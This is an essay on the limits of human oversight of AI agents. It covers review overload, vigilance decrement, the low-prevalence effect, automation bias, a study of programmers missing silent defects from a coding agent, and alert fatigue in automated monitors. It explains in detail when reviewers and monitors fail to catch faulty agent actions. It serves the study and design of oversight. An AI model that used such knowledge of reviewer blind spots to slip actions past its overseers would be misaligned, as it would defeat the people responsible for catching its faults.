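The share of the company's pull requests that reverted an earlier one fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if overload had let many more faults through. Developers who took up AI tools did not see their own share of reverts rise either. Once He and colleagues allowed for how busy developers were, those who submitted AI-written changes did not follow them with bug fixes unusually often. The share of pull requests that got merged stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%. These results are evidence against the simple account in which more output leads to thinner review and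 therefore worse code. Much of the earlier reviewing may have caught little that would have led to a revert, or the automated reviewers may have caught such faults instead.

But neither rate is a good measure of missed faults. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, so it can stay high because they have become lenient. In the patent research, too, grants went up, and the harm appeared only in the validity of the granted patents. The revert rate counts only changes that someone found faulty and removed instead of repairing. It therefore misses security holes that nobody has found, faults that cause an incident months later, and code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out gradual harm.

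Delays are a clearer sign of strain. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from start to finish at the peak in 2025. This figure then fell because more changes bypassed careful human review. For pull requests that did get a human review with comments, the same cutoff rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

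The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and wanted them to succeed, so other firms may see smaller changes. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports some of the same decline in human review in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line of AI-assisted code as they had written per line of code in early 2024. The figure was 46% for pull requests without traceable AI use, which suggests that a large volume of AI-written changes may also reduce the attention reviewers give to human-written ones.

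Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how often people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human pull requests. Where projects did skip review, they skipped it for 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes, so maintainers seem to decide what to leave unread by how risky it looks. However, these figures count any review, including an approval without comment.

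### Mental strain

A Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey published in *Harvard Business Review* examined how this work feels to the people doing it. The survey covered 1,488 US workers at large companies, according to BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). BCG uses "AI brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it at some point. The share was 18% among software engineers, ITPro reports, and 26% in marketing.

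The design firm Big Medium, which quotes the article at length, reports that people whose work with AI involved a high degree of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those with a low degree. Self-rated productivity rose when people added a second tool, rose less with a third, and dipped beyond three. One engineering manager described rereading the same material and working harder at managing the tools than at solving the problem. But people who used AI to take over routine tasks had burnout scores 15% lower than those who did not.

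People can reasonably report their own fatigue, but the other results need more care. People who oversee a lot of AI may have had more demanding jobs to begin with, and a survey can't separate the effects of the oversight from those of the job. The dip after three tools is in how productive people felt, and a tool is not the same as an agent, so "three" is not an estimate of fan-out. The survey also doesn't show whether tired reviewers miss more faults, and people may be poor judges of that themselves. In a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, participants felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error.

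The survey's researchers recommend setting limits on how many agents one person oversees, much as companies limit how many people report to one manager.

### Limiting what people may submit

Naito proposes limiting the amount of work that reaches reviewers at patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit and AI has made submitting easier. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November.

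Under Naito's proposal, an institution would fix its reviewers' total time each week, for example at 100 hours, and carry unfinished work over. Each submission would get a score based on things anyone can count, such as claims, pages and references, compared with the median in its field. A submission with twice the median number of claims and three times the median number of pages would score 6 if both had equal weight. Short submissions within a person's allowance would go straight into the queue. For anything beyond that, the submitter would have to spend time waiting under a verified identity. Naito rejects charging a fee instead, because one high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many others.

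The scheme deliberately avoids judging content. If an AI system chose what to let in, its errors would affect who gets a review, and if people chose, they would use up the time the scheme is meant to save. Parts of the scheme already exist. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv began to limit each person to two submissions a month, and the European Patent Office charges extra for every claim beyond the fifteenth. After the office introduced such fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, which shows how quickly people adapt to rules based on counts.

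The main drawback is delay for people with legitimate work. If submissions keep growing by a fixed percentage, the share that gets in has to shrink towards zero, or the backlog grows without limit. Page counts can also be a poor measure of how hard something is to review, and rules like this attract legal challenges. The US patent office adopted a limit of 25 claims in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after a court case. In Naito's own simulation, which uses assumed rather than measured inputs, the scheme delays overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. Most of the simulated cases lose that advantage if the effect wears off within about six years.

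A company that runs its own agents has an easier problem because it controls how much they submit. It can limit how many agents run or how many unreviewed changes may be open at once. With such a limit, the team with 480 minutes of reviewing time would accept 48 changes a day instead of 60. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, if each reviewer had taken on no more work than in early 2025, reviewers could have handled only about half of the pull requests that developers opened in April 2026.

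## Watching for rare failures

Limiting the queue gives reviewers time to look at each change, but they still have to notice the faulty one among many sound ones. Psychologists have found three separate reasons why people miss rare faults: they get worse at detecting them the longer they watch, they demand stronger evidence for things they seldom see, and they check less when a machine has usually been right. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, a break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it doesn't make faults any less rare.

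### Time on watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on radar, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. In the clock test he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to report an occasional jump of double length. Their performance declined over two hours, most noticeably after the first 30 minutes, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Later researchers found that it can begin within five minutes, depending on the task's demands.

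Researchers still disagree about the cause of the vigilance decrement. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* describes the leading account, which is that watching for rare events is hard work that drains a limited pool of attention. A rival account is that the work is so dull that the mind wanders. A third combines the two, holding that people gradually lose control over their attention, so more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. The cause matters for the design of oversight because reviewers need less to do if they are drained, but may need more if they are bored.

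It is also unclear how large the decrement is outside the laboratory. The experiments that show it typically last from 40 minutes to several hours and present a continuous stream of repetitive stimuli. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* reports that the size of the decrement varies with features of the task. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts the signals in these experiments, which vanish quickly, with medical and airport screening, where the image stays until the person moves on. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists air traffic control, nuclear power plants and baggage screening among the places where the decrement occurs, but this doesn't show how much it matters there. At work, nobody usually knows how many signals a person missed, so hour-by-hour hit rates are hard to obtain.

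Watching the live logs of several agents all afternoon is much more like Mackworth's clock test than reading diffs at one's own pace is.

### Rare targets

People also miss rare things when they are fresh and the image stays in view. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered displays that somewhat resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

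*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found nearly the same pattern with photographs of everyday objects. The researchers told people how common the target tools would be and asked them to treat the task like airport security, where missing a dangerous item is unacceptable. Ten people worked under the ordinary rules.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity |
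|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they demand before saying yes. The ability to tell them apart is sensitivity, and the amount of evidence is the criterion. With h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and z for the function that converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, sensitivity is:

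z(h) − z(f)

Applying the formula to group averages gives only a rough value, but that value is the same in all three rows. As tools became rarer, misses rose and false alarms fell. People apparently remained just as able to recognise a tool but became less willing to say they had seen one.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

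People may also stop looking sooner. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, responses just before a missed tool were 231 milliseconds faster than those just before a detected one. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, boredom helps explain misses of rare targets as well as misses during long watches.

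### The best criterion

Demanding more evidence for rare things is often sensible. Suppose that an action looks suspicious, and let L be how many times likelier a dangerous action is to look like this than a safe one. If the base rate is b, the odds that this action is dangerous are:

L × b ÷ (1 − b)

Flagging the action is worthwhile if these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. (This assumes that correct decisions cost nothing.) Rearranging gives the rule that a reviewer should flag the action when:

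L > ((1 − b) ÷ b) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The best threshold for flagging an action depends on how common dangerous actions are and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose missing a dangerous action is as bad as flagging a safe one. If 50% of actions are dangerous, the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so the reviewer should flag an action whenever the evidence is more likely if the action is dangerous than if it is safe. If 1% are dangerous, the threshold is 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99, so the evidence has to be 99 times as likely if the action is dangerous.

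The effect on the hit rate can be drastic. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 checks 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the evidence from safe and dangerous actions follows two bell curves of equal width. The last column counts each false alarm as one unit of harm and each miss as 99.

| Criterion | Dangerous actions caught | False alarms | Errors in total | Cost if a miss costs 99 |
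|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 157 | 159 | 314 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 894 |
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 990 |

Shifting to a criterion of 99 is rational when misses and false alarms are equally harmful, because it minimizes the total number of errors. It lets nine of the ten dangerous actions through, and makes only slightly fewer errors than approving everything. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion falls back to 1, and the errors of a reviewer who keeps using 99 do nearly three times as much harm as they would at 1.

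Reviewers may well give too much weight to false alarms, which take up their own time immediately, and too little to misses, which may harm someone else months later. Knowing the stakes may not be enough to correct this, since Fleck and Mitroff's participants became more reluctant to report tools despite being warned about dangerous items. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* says that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this habit.

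A particular fault can also be much rarer than the overall base rate suggests. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection fell steeply for the rarest items. In a luggage-screening game, players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If an agent often makes small mistakes but almost never deletes a production database, a reviewer who is used to finding the small mistakes could still be badly prepared for the deletion.

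### From pictures to professional work

Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers in normal work than in a later session where six radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer. This is strong evidence, because the images were the same and the readers were experts. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, also found that trained screeners miss rare targets.

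People do not always miss rare targets more often. Nakashima and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because their task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that also found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

Fleck and Mitroff let another ten people press a key to reverse their previous answer, and these people missed 4%, 10% and 10% of tools as the base rate fell. The researchers concluded that people had often seen the tool and answered "no" out of habit. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct themselves did not remove the effect. Fleck and Mitroff's explanation also fits quick, repetitive decisions best. People in their experiment answered in under three seconds on average, which is more like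 clicking through approval prompts than studying a diff for ten minutes.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies where people were told after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that "no" was correct. Without feedback, people sorting things into categories sometimes shift the other way. As a category becomes rare, they begin to include milder examples in it. A reviewer seldom learns promptly whether an approval was right, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate the problem. But a silent fault causes no immediate trouble, so approving one may look to the reviewer much like a correct decision.

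### Trust in a machine that usually works

Unlike the people in these search experiments, reviewers of agents have a machine to rely on, which introduces two further problems. Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less closely because it has been reliable. Automation bias, which the EU AI Act names, means over-relying on a machine's output. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and sought to explain them together in terms of attention.

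The effects of trust and low prevalence are hard to separate in practice, because a reliable agent's faults are also rare. The distinction matters because a reviewer affected by low prevalence would demand too much evidence before reporting a fault, even in a colleague's work, whereas one affected by automation bias might never look for evidence. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to keep the fault rate fixed and change only what reviewers believe about where the work came from.

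Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described behaviour resembling complacency. One checked an AI system's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing well. Another started checking again only after an AI cited a nonexistent article. Several did not realise they had been careless until something went wrong.

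### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran the controlled study of 36 people mentioned in the previous section. The participants were 19 to 35 years old. Six described themselves as beginner Python programmers, 23 as intermediate and 7 as advanced. Each had a coding agent write six short functions for running a gym, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a silent defect and one had a visible defect.

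The study's software ran automatic checks on the code. Code with a visible defect failed these checks, and a comment explained the problem, but code with a silent defect passed. Participants had to get a pass before moving on, though the instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

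They resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The rate varied widely from task to task.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| Attendance | drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment | keeps a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 |
| Waiting list | keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 |
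| Tags | treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Billing | ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

Participants' confidence was almost no help in predicting success. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat better predictors, averaging 4.1 for resolved defects and 3.5 for missed ones, but were useful mainly for comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. When they resolved the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, probably reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished success from failure.

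Most people who missed a defect had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the automatic checks. In 23 cases they ran a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants didn't recognise the evidence in five of those cases, and in four they recognised the defect but didn't fix it, which left 26 successes. Two other successes came about in different ways.

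In the billing task, finding the defect depends on the choice of test. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might miss it. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. A reviewer has to suspect refunds before thinking of that test, so telling people to "check carefully" may achieve little.

Participants with more programming skill resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents showed no such association. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing the results of their first three solutions. They did extra checking about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91%), but in the second round more of it exposed the defect and they recognised the defect more often. One participant said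 the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions, so some of the gain may be specific to the experiment.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this effect is real, one correct task is enough to restore unwarranted trust.

The evidence for that is thin, and Dissanayake and colleagues themselves call the finding suggestive. The 11 cases came from six people. One group may also have had more of the harder tasks, and only the equipment and waiting-list tasks appeared in both. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each task's average (p = .020), but those averages rest on 11 or 12 attempts. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the two groups add up to 13 successes in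 35 tasks, while the 40% given elsewhere for the same tasks means 14. Adding the extra success to the first group reproduces one of the published test results and changes little, but adding it to the second would double that group's count.

The 39% figure has limits too. The tasks were short and had little at stake, and several participants said they would check important work more carefully. Nobody reviewed the same code believing a person had written it, so the study can't show how many misses were due to automation bias and how many to well-hidden defects. Defects were also common, with a silent one in a third of the tasks and a visible one in another third. If reviewers miss rare defects more often, as people do with rare targets in visual search, those checking a mostly reliable agent would miss a larger share.

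### Seeded faults

If people miss faults because they are rare, adding known faults should help. Airports in many countries already do this. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener at once if they spot it. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeding also improves detection of the real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered throughout or grouped in the middle. Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the real displays without a detectable rise in false alarms. In a later eye-tracking experiment with 32 people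 and two possible targets, the hit rate rose from 68% to 76%.

The improvement did not extend to targets that were never seeded. In another experiment, 160 students looked for a T or an O. When every seeded display contained the same letter, they found more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking showed that they inspected no more items in total but looked first at items that resembled the seeded letter, which may explain the result. Someone who seeds an agent's work with deleted tests might therefore make reviewers better at noticing deleted tests but no better at noticing leaked passwords, or faults that nobody has thought of.

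Seeding also takes a lot of fake cases. Adding 50 displays with planted targets to 250 displays, 25 of which had real targets, raised the base rate from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a set of 1,000 agent actions with 10 dangerous ones, a company would have to add 320 fakes, and its reviewers would have to read them all. The company would also have to make sure that a fake action could never run, even if someone approved it.

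Earlier trials gave less encouraging results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues had tried seven remedies by 2007, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues' false alarm rates were around 2% or less, so a modest change would have been hard to see. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

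Seeding is more clearly useful for measurement. A company that knows which actions are faulty can calculate what share of them its reviewers catch, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers. A few seeds, added slowly, would be enough and would hardly change the base rate.

Kunar and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, exaggerated how many cancers people had missed in a mammogram task, which made them much more willing to report one. A company that deceived its own reviewers this way would probably lose their trust once they found out, and would have to handle extra false alarms in the meantime.

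### Breaks and second readers

Researchers have studied breaks for decades as a remedy for the vigilance decrement, but breaks are less promising against the misses caused by low prevalence. Fleck and Mitroff strongly encouraged people to rest after every 200 displays, yet those who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31% of the rarest tools. The experiment had no group without breaks, so it can't show whether breaks reduced the miss rate. Slowing people down has not worked well either. Becker and colleagues list several failures, including a forced delay before answering and eye-tracking feedback that showed people which areas they had not looked at.

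A second reader could help with all three causes, but Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. If two readers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are independent, only 9% of faults will get past both. Their misses are likely to overlap more than that, because some faults are hard for everyone and both readers see the same low base rate.

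The figures from *Looks Fine to Me* give an idea of how much the benefit of a second reader shrinks when both readers tend to miss the same defects. Participants missed 61% of silent defects on average, so a simple calculation suggests that two independent readers would both miss 37% (0.61 × 0.61). Calculating this for each task and averaging the results gives 41%. The pair would miss only about 6% for billing, but 84% for the timetable. A second reader is most useful for faults that a single reader usually catches anyway. Giving the second reader a different job, such as testing a particular list of requirements, might reduce the overlap.

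The second reading also takes time that overloaded teams lack, so reading some changes twice would leave more of the others unread.

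## Alert fatigue

An automatic monitor, often another AI model, can check every output and alert a person only when something looks wrong. This spares the reviewer most of the reading, but many of the alerts will be false. Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to alerts when many arrive and few matter. Researchers have studied it mostly in hospitals, aviation and industrial control rooms.

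### Why an accurate monitor gives mostly false alerts

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 outputs with a base rate of 0.1%, so that 10 are faulty. It has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. With b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is:

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 0.043

The monitor flags 9 of the 10 faulty outputs and about 200 of the 9,990 sound ones. It classifies 98% of all outputs correctly, but only one in 23 of its about 209 alerts is true. Statisticians call the share of alerts that are true the positive predictive value.

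A higher hit rate would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all ten faults would still give about 210 alerts, 200 of them false. Improving the agent lowers the share of alerts that are true. If only one output in 10,000 were faulty, the original monitor would still give about 200 false alerts and would usually catch the single fault, so about one alert in 223 would be true.

The monitor is still useful. The 209 flagged outputs contain nine faults, while 209 outputs picked at random would contain 0.2 on average. But after dismissing twenty or so alerts in a row, the reviewer still has to treat the next one as possibly true, which is hard.

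### Overload or desensitisation

Alert fatigue has two common explanations. One is overload, in which people receive more alerts than they have the time or mental capacity to sort. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it. An organisation should send fewer useless alerts if the cause is overload, but it could keep the number the same and change how the alerts look if the cause is desensitisation.

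*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians' software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as that a patient was due a vaccine or cancer screening. The median clinician received more than 4,000 a year and accepted 19% of them.

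If overload were the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative reminders should have accepted fewer reminders. A million reminders were too many to judge by hand, so the researchers counted a reminder as probably uninformative if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. About a quarter were repeats. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-point rise in the percentage of repeats. It did not vary with a clinician's number of patients or visits.

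To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders, expecting acceptance to peak early and then fall. Acceptance followed this pattern for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

Ancker and colleagues conclude that their results fit overload and not desensitisation, but the evidence for both parts of that conclusion is weaker than it appears. At the median of 3.2 reminders a visit, adding one that nobody accepts would lower the acceptance rate by 24% even if clinicians paid just as much attention to the rest. That is within the margin of error of the 30% drop they found (18% to 40%), so dilution alone could explain the result. The evidence against desensitisation is also limited, because six reminders are few and clinicians who receive thousands a year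 may already have lost most of their sensitivity. In a randomised trial they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a study fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, which does look like desensitisation.

The responses to repeated reminders could fit either explanation, or neither. After dismissing a reminder the first time, clinicians dismissed 88% of its later appearances for the same patient, compared with 52% after accepting it. Some of them had presumably made a decision about the patient and saw no reason to change it.

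### What an override rate measures

Hospitals also use software that warns of dangerous prescriptions, and clinicians override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46% and 96%. In the clinics Ancker and colleagues studied, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

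These rates do not measure fatigue, because overriding a bad alert is the right response. Across the studies in the review, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at primary care practices where the hospital had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and clinicians still overrode 60% of those that remained. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Other clinicians may have made better or worse decisions.

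In their review of systematic reviews, Ray and Wilson (2026) note that researchers have no well-defined criteria for identifying alert fatigue. Clinicians' own reports are not conclusive either. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some clinicians reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

A company that monitors agents could sample dismissed alerts and have someone examine them thoroughly, as these researchers did. Without that check, a low response rate could mean either a bad monitor or an inattentive reviewer. Doctors may also have better grounds for overriding alerts than reviewers do, because they often know something about the patient that the software does not, while a reviewer may have only the trace the monitor has already processed.

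### Alarm floods

Alerts can also arrive in bursts, when people have the least time for them. In July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists excessive alarms among the causes and states that they made the operators' response less effective. The control system also showed a valve as open when it was shut. The operators needed to find this error, but the alarms made that harder, as did displays that gave no proper overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With so many failures at once, nobody can say how much difference fewer alarms would have made.

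Process industries have since adopted guidance on how often alarms may reach an operator. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that run industrial plants, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. At one every ten minutes, the 209 alerts in the example would take a reviewer about 35 hours. Designers of monitors usually start from what the monitor can detect rather than from what a person can handle, as this guidance does.

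The average alarm rate is a poor guide to an emergency, when one fault can set off alarms all over a plant. AI agents that share a tool could cause the same problem. If a database fails, forty agents may report forty different errors within a minute, and the reviewer has to work out that they have one cause.

### Responding to alerts and relying on silence

An alert system gives people information when it is silent as well as when it sounds. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is taking no action as long as there is no alert. For example, a nurse who ignores an alarm shows low compliance, while one who keeps checking a patient although the monitor is quiet shows low reliance.

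Ideally, compliance would depend on the share of alerts that are true, and reliance on the share of unflagged outputs that are sound. In the example, only 4% of the alerts are true, while 9,790 of the 9,791 unflagged outputs are sound. A reviewer would be right to doubt each alert and leave the unflagged outputs alone, at least if missing one of the ten faults is tolerable.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge went out of its safe range and the students had to press a key. One group had no aid, another had an alarm that was always right, and the other two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these less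 reliable alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Average time to respond to a failure | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.0 |
| Always right | 0.42 seconds | 3.2 |
| Prone to misses | 0.88 seconds | 2.6 |
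| Prone to false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.0 |

Students with the miss-prone alarm did about as well on the gauge as those without one, with no statistically significant differences. When their alarm sounded, they responded as fast as students whose alarm was always right, so the misses had not reduced their compliance. They also caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed, but this took some of their attention away from the joystick.

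The false alarms did more damage. They slowed the students' response even to true alarms, probably because the students checked the gauge each time before pressing the key. The students still went along with 35% of the false alarms. They also steered worse than students with a perfect alarm while the alarm was silent, even though it never missed a failure and they had no reason to watch the gauge then. The false alarms had apparently made them distrust the whole system, even when it was silent.

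Dixon and colleagues suggest that this happens because people notice false alarms at once but can overlook misses. The number of interruptions could also explain it. In some other experiments, misses also reduced compliance a little, and in others the two responses were largely independent. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had about eight students.

The result about misses is the least likely to carry over to oversight of agents. The students had one gauge to watch, expected the alarm to miss most failures, and found out after every trial whether they had been right. A reviewer cannot check 10,000 outputs for the one that the monitor missed, and may never learn of the miss.

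### The 70% threshold

If false alarms can leave people worse off than having no alarm, there may be a level of accuracy below which a monitor is not worth having. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated that level at about 70%. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with an imperfect aid than without it. A line fitted through the scores crossed from harm to benefit where the aid was right 70% of the time, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points either way.

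An aid that people are free to ignore can still be worse than nothing, partly because they may not ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better without it. Checking the alarms also takes attention from other work.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis with stricter study selection and used effect sizes instead of statistical significance. It put the crossing point at 65%, with a margin of error from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and without them there would have been no crossing point.

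The threshold also uses overall accuracy, which is easy to inflate when faults are rare. The monitor in the example is 98% accurate, well above the 70% threshold, yet it raises 22 false alerts for every true one. Rein and colleagues had this problem with software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to come too close. Its accuracy was above or below the threshold depending on how many harmless pairs of aircraft they counted.

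The same analysis found no reliable link between the share of alerts that are true and people's performance, so that share may not be a better basis for a threshold. In one visual search experiment, an aid whose alerts were true only 23% of the time helped students considerably. In a flight simulation with several simultaneous tasks, an aid whose alerts were true 56% of the time made students do much worse. The work people set aside to check an alert probably matters as much as how often alerts are true, so there is little reason to expect one cutoff to work for every monitor.

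### Raising the threshold

The most direct way to reduce false alerts is to require stronger evidence before the monitor raises an alert. The table shows how this would affect the monitor in the example, assuming that the evidence from sound and faulty outputs follows two bell curves of equal width.

| False alarm rate | Total alerts | Share that are true | Faults caught, out of 10 | Faults let through |
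|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 209 | 4% | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2% | 27 | 25% | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.05% | 10 | 51% | 5.2 | 4.8 |

Cutting the alerts from 209 to 27 saves the reviewer 182 checks but misses about two more faults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what those faults could do and on how well the reviewer would have handled the longer list. If fatigue made the reviewer dismiss a third of the true alerts among the 209, the reviewer would catch only six faults, fewer than a fully attentive reviewer would catch from the 27.

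The experiment by Dixon and colleagues supports a higher threshold, because the miss-prone alarm did less harm than the one prone to false alarms. But the students made up for nearly all the misses themselves. If nobody reads the outputs a monitor passes, every extra miss goes uncorrected.

Showing reviewers the evidence for each alert may allow a lower alert threshold. In laboratory experiments where at most half of the alarms were true, most people left many alarms unanswered, but they did this far less when they could check whether an alarm was valid. A monitor that quotes the suspicious command next to its alert lets the reviewer start checking immediately.

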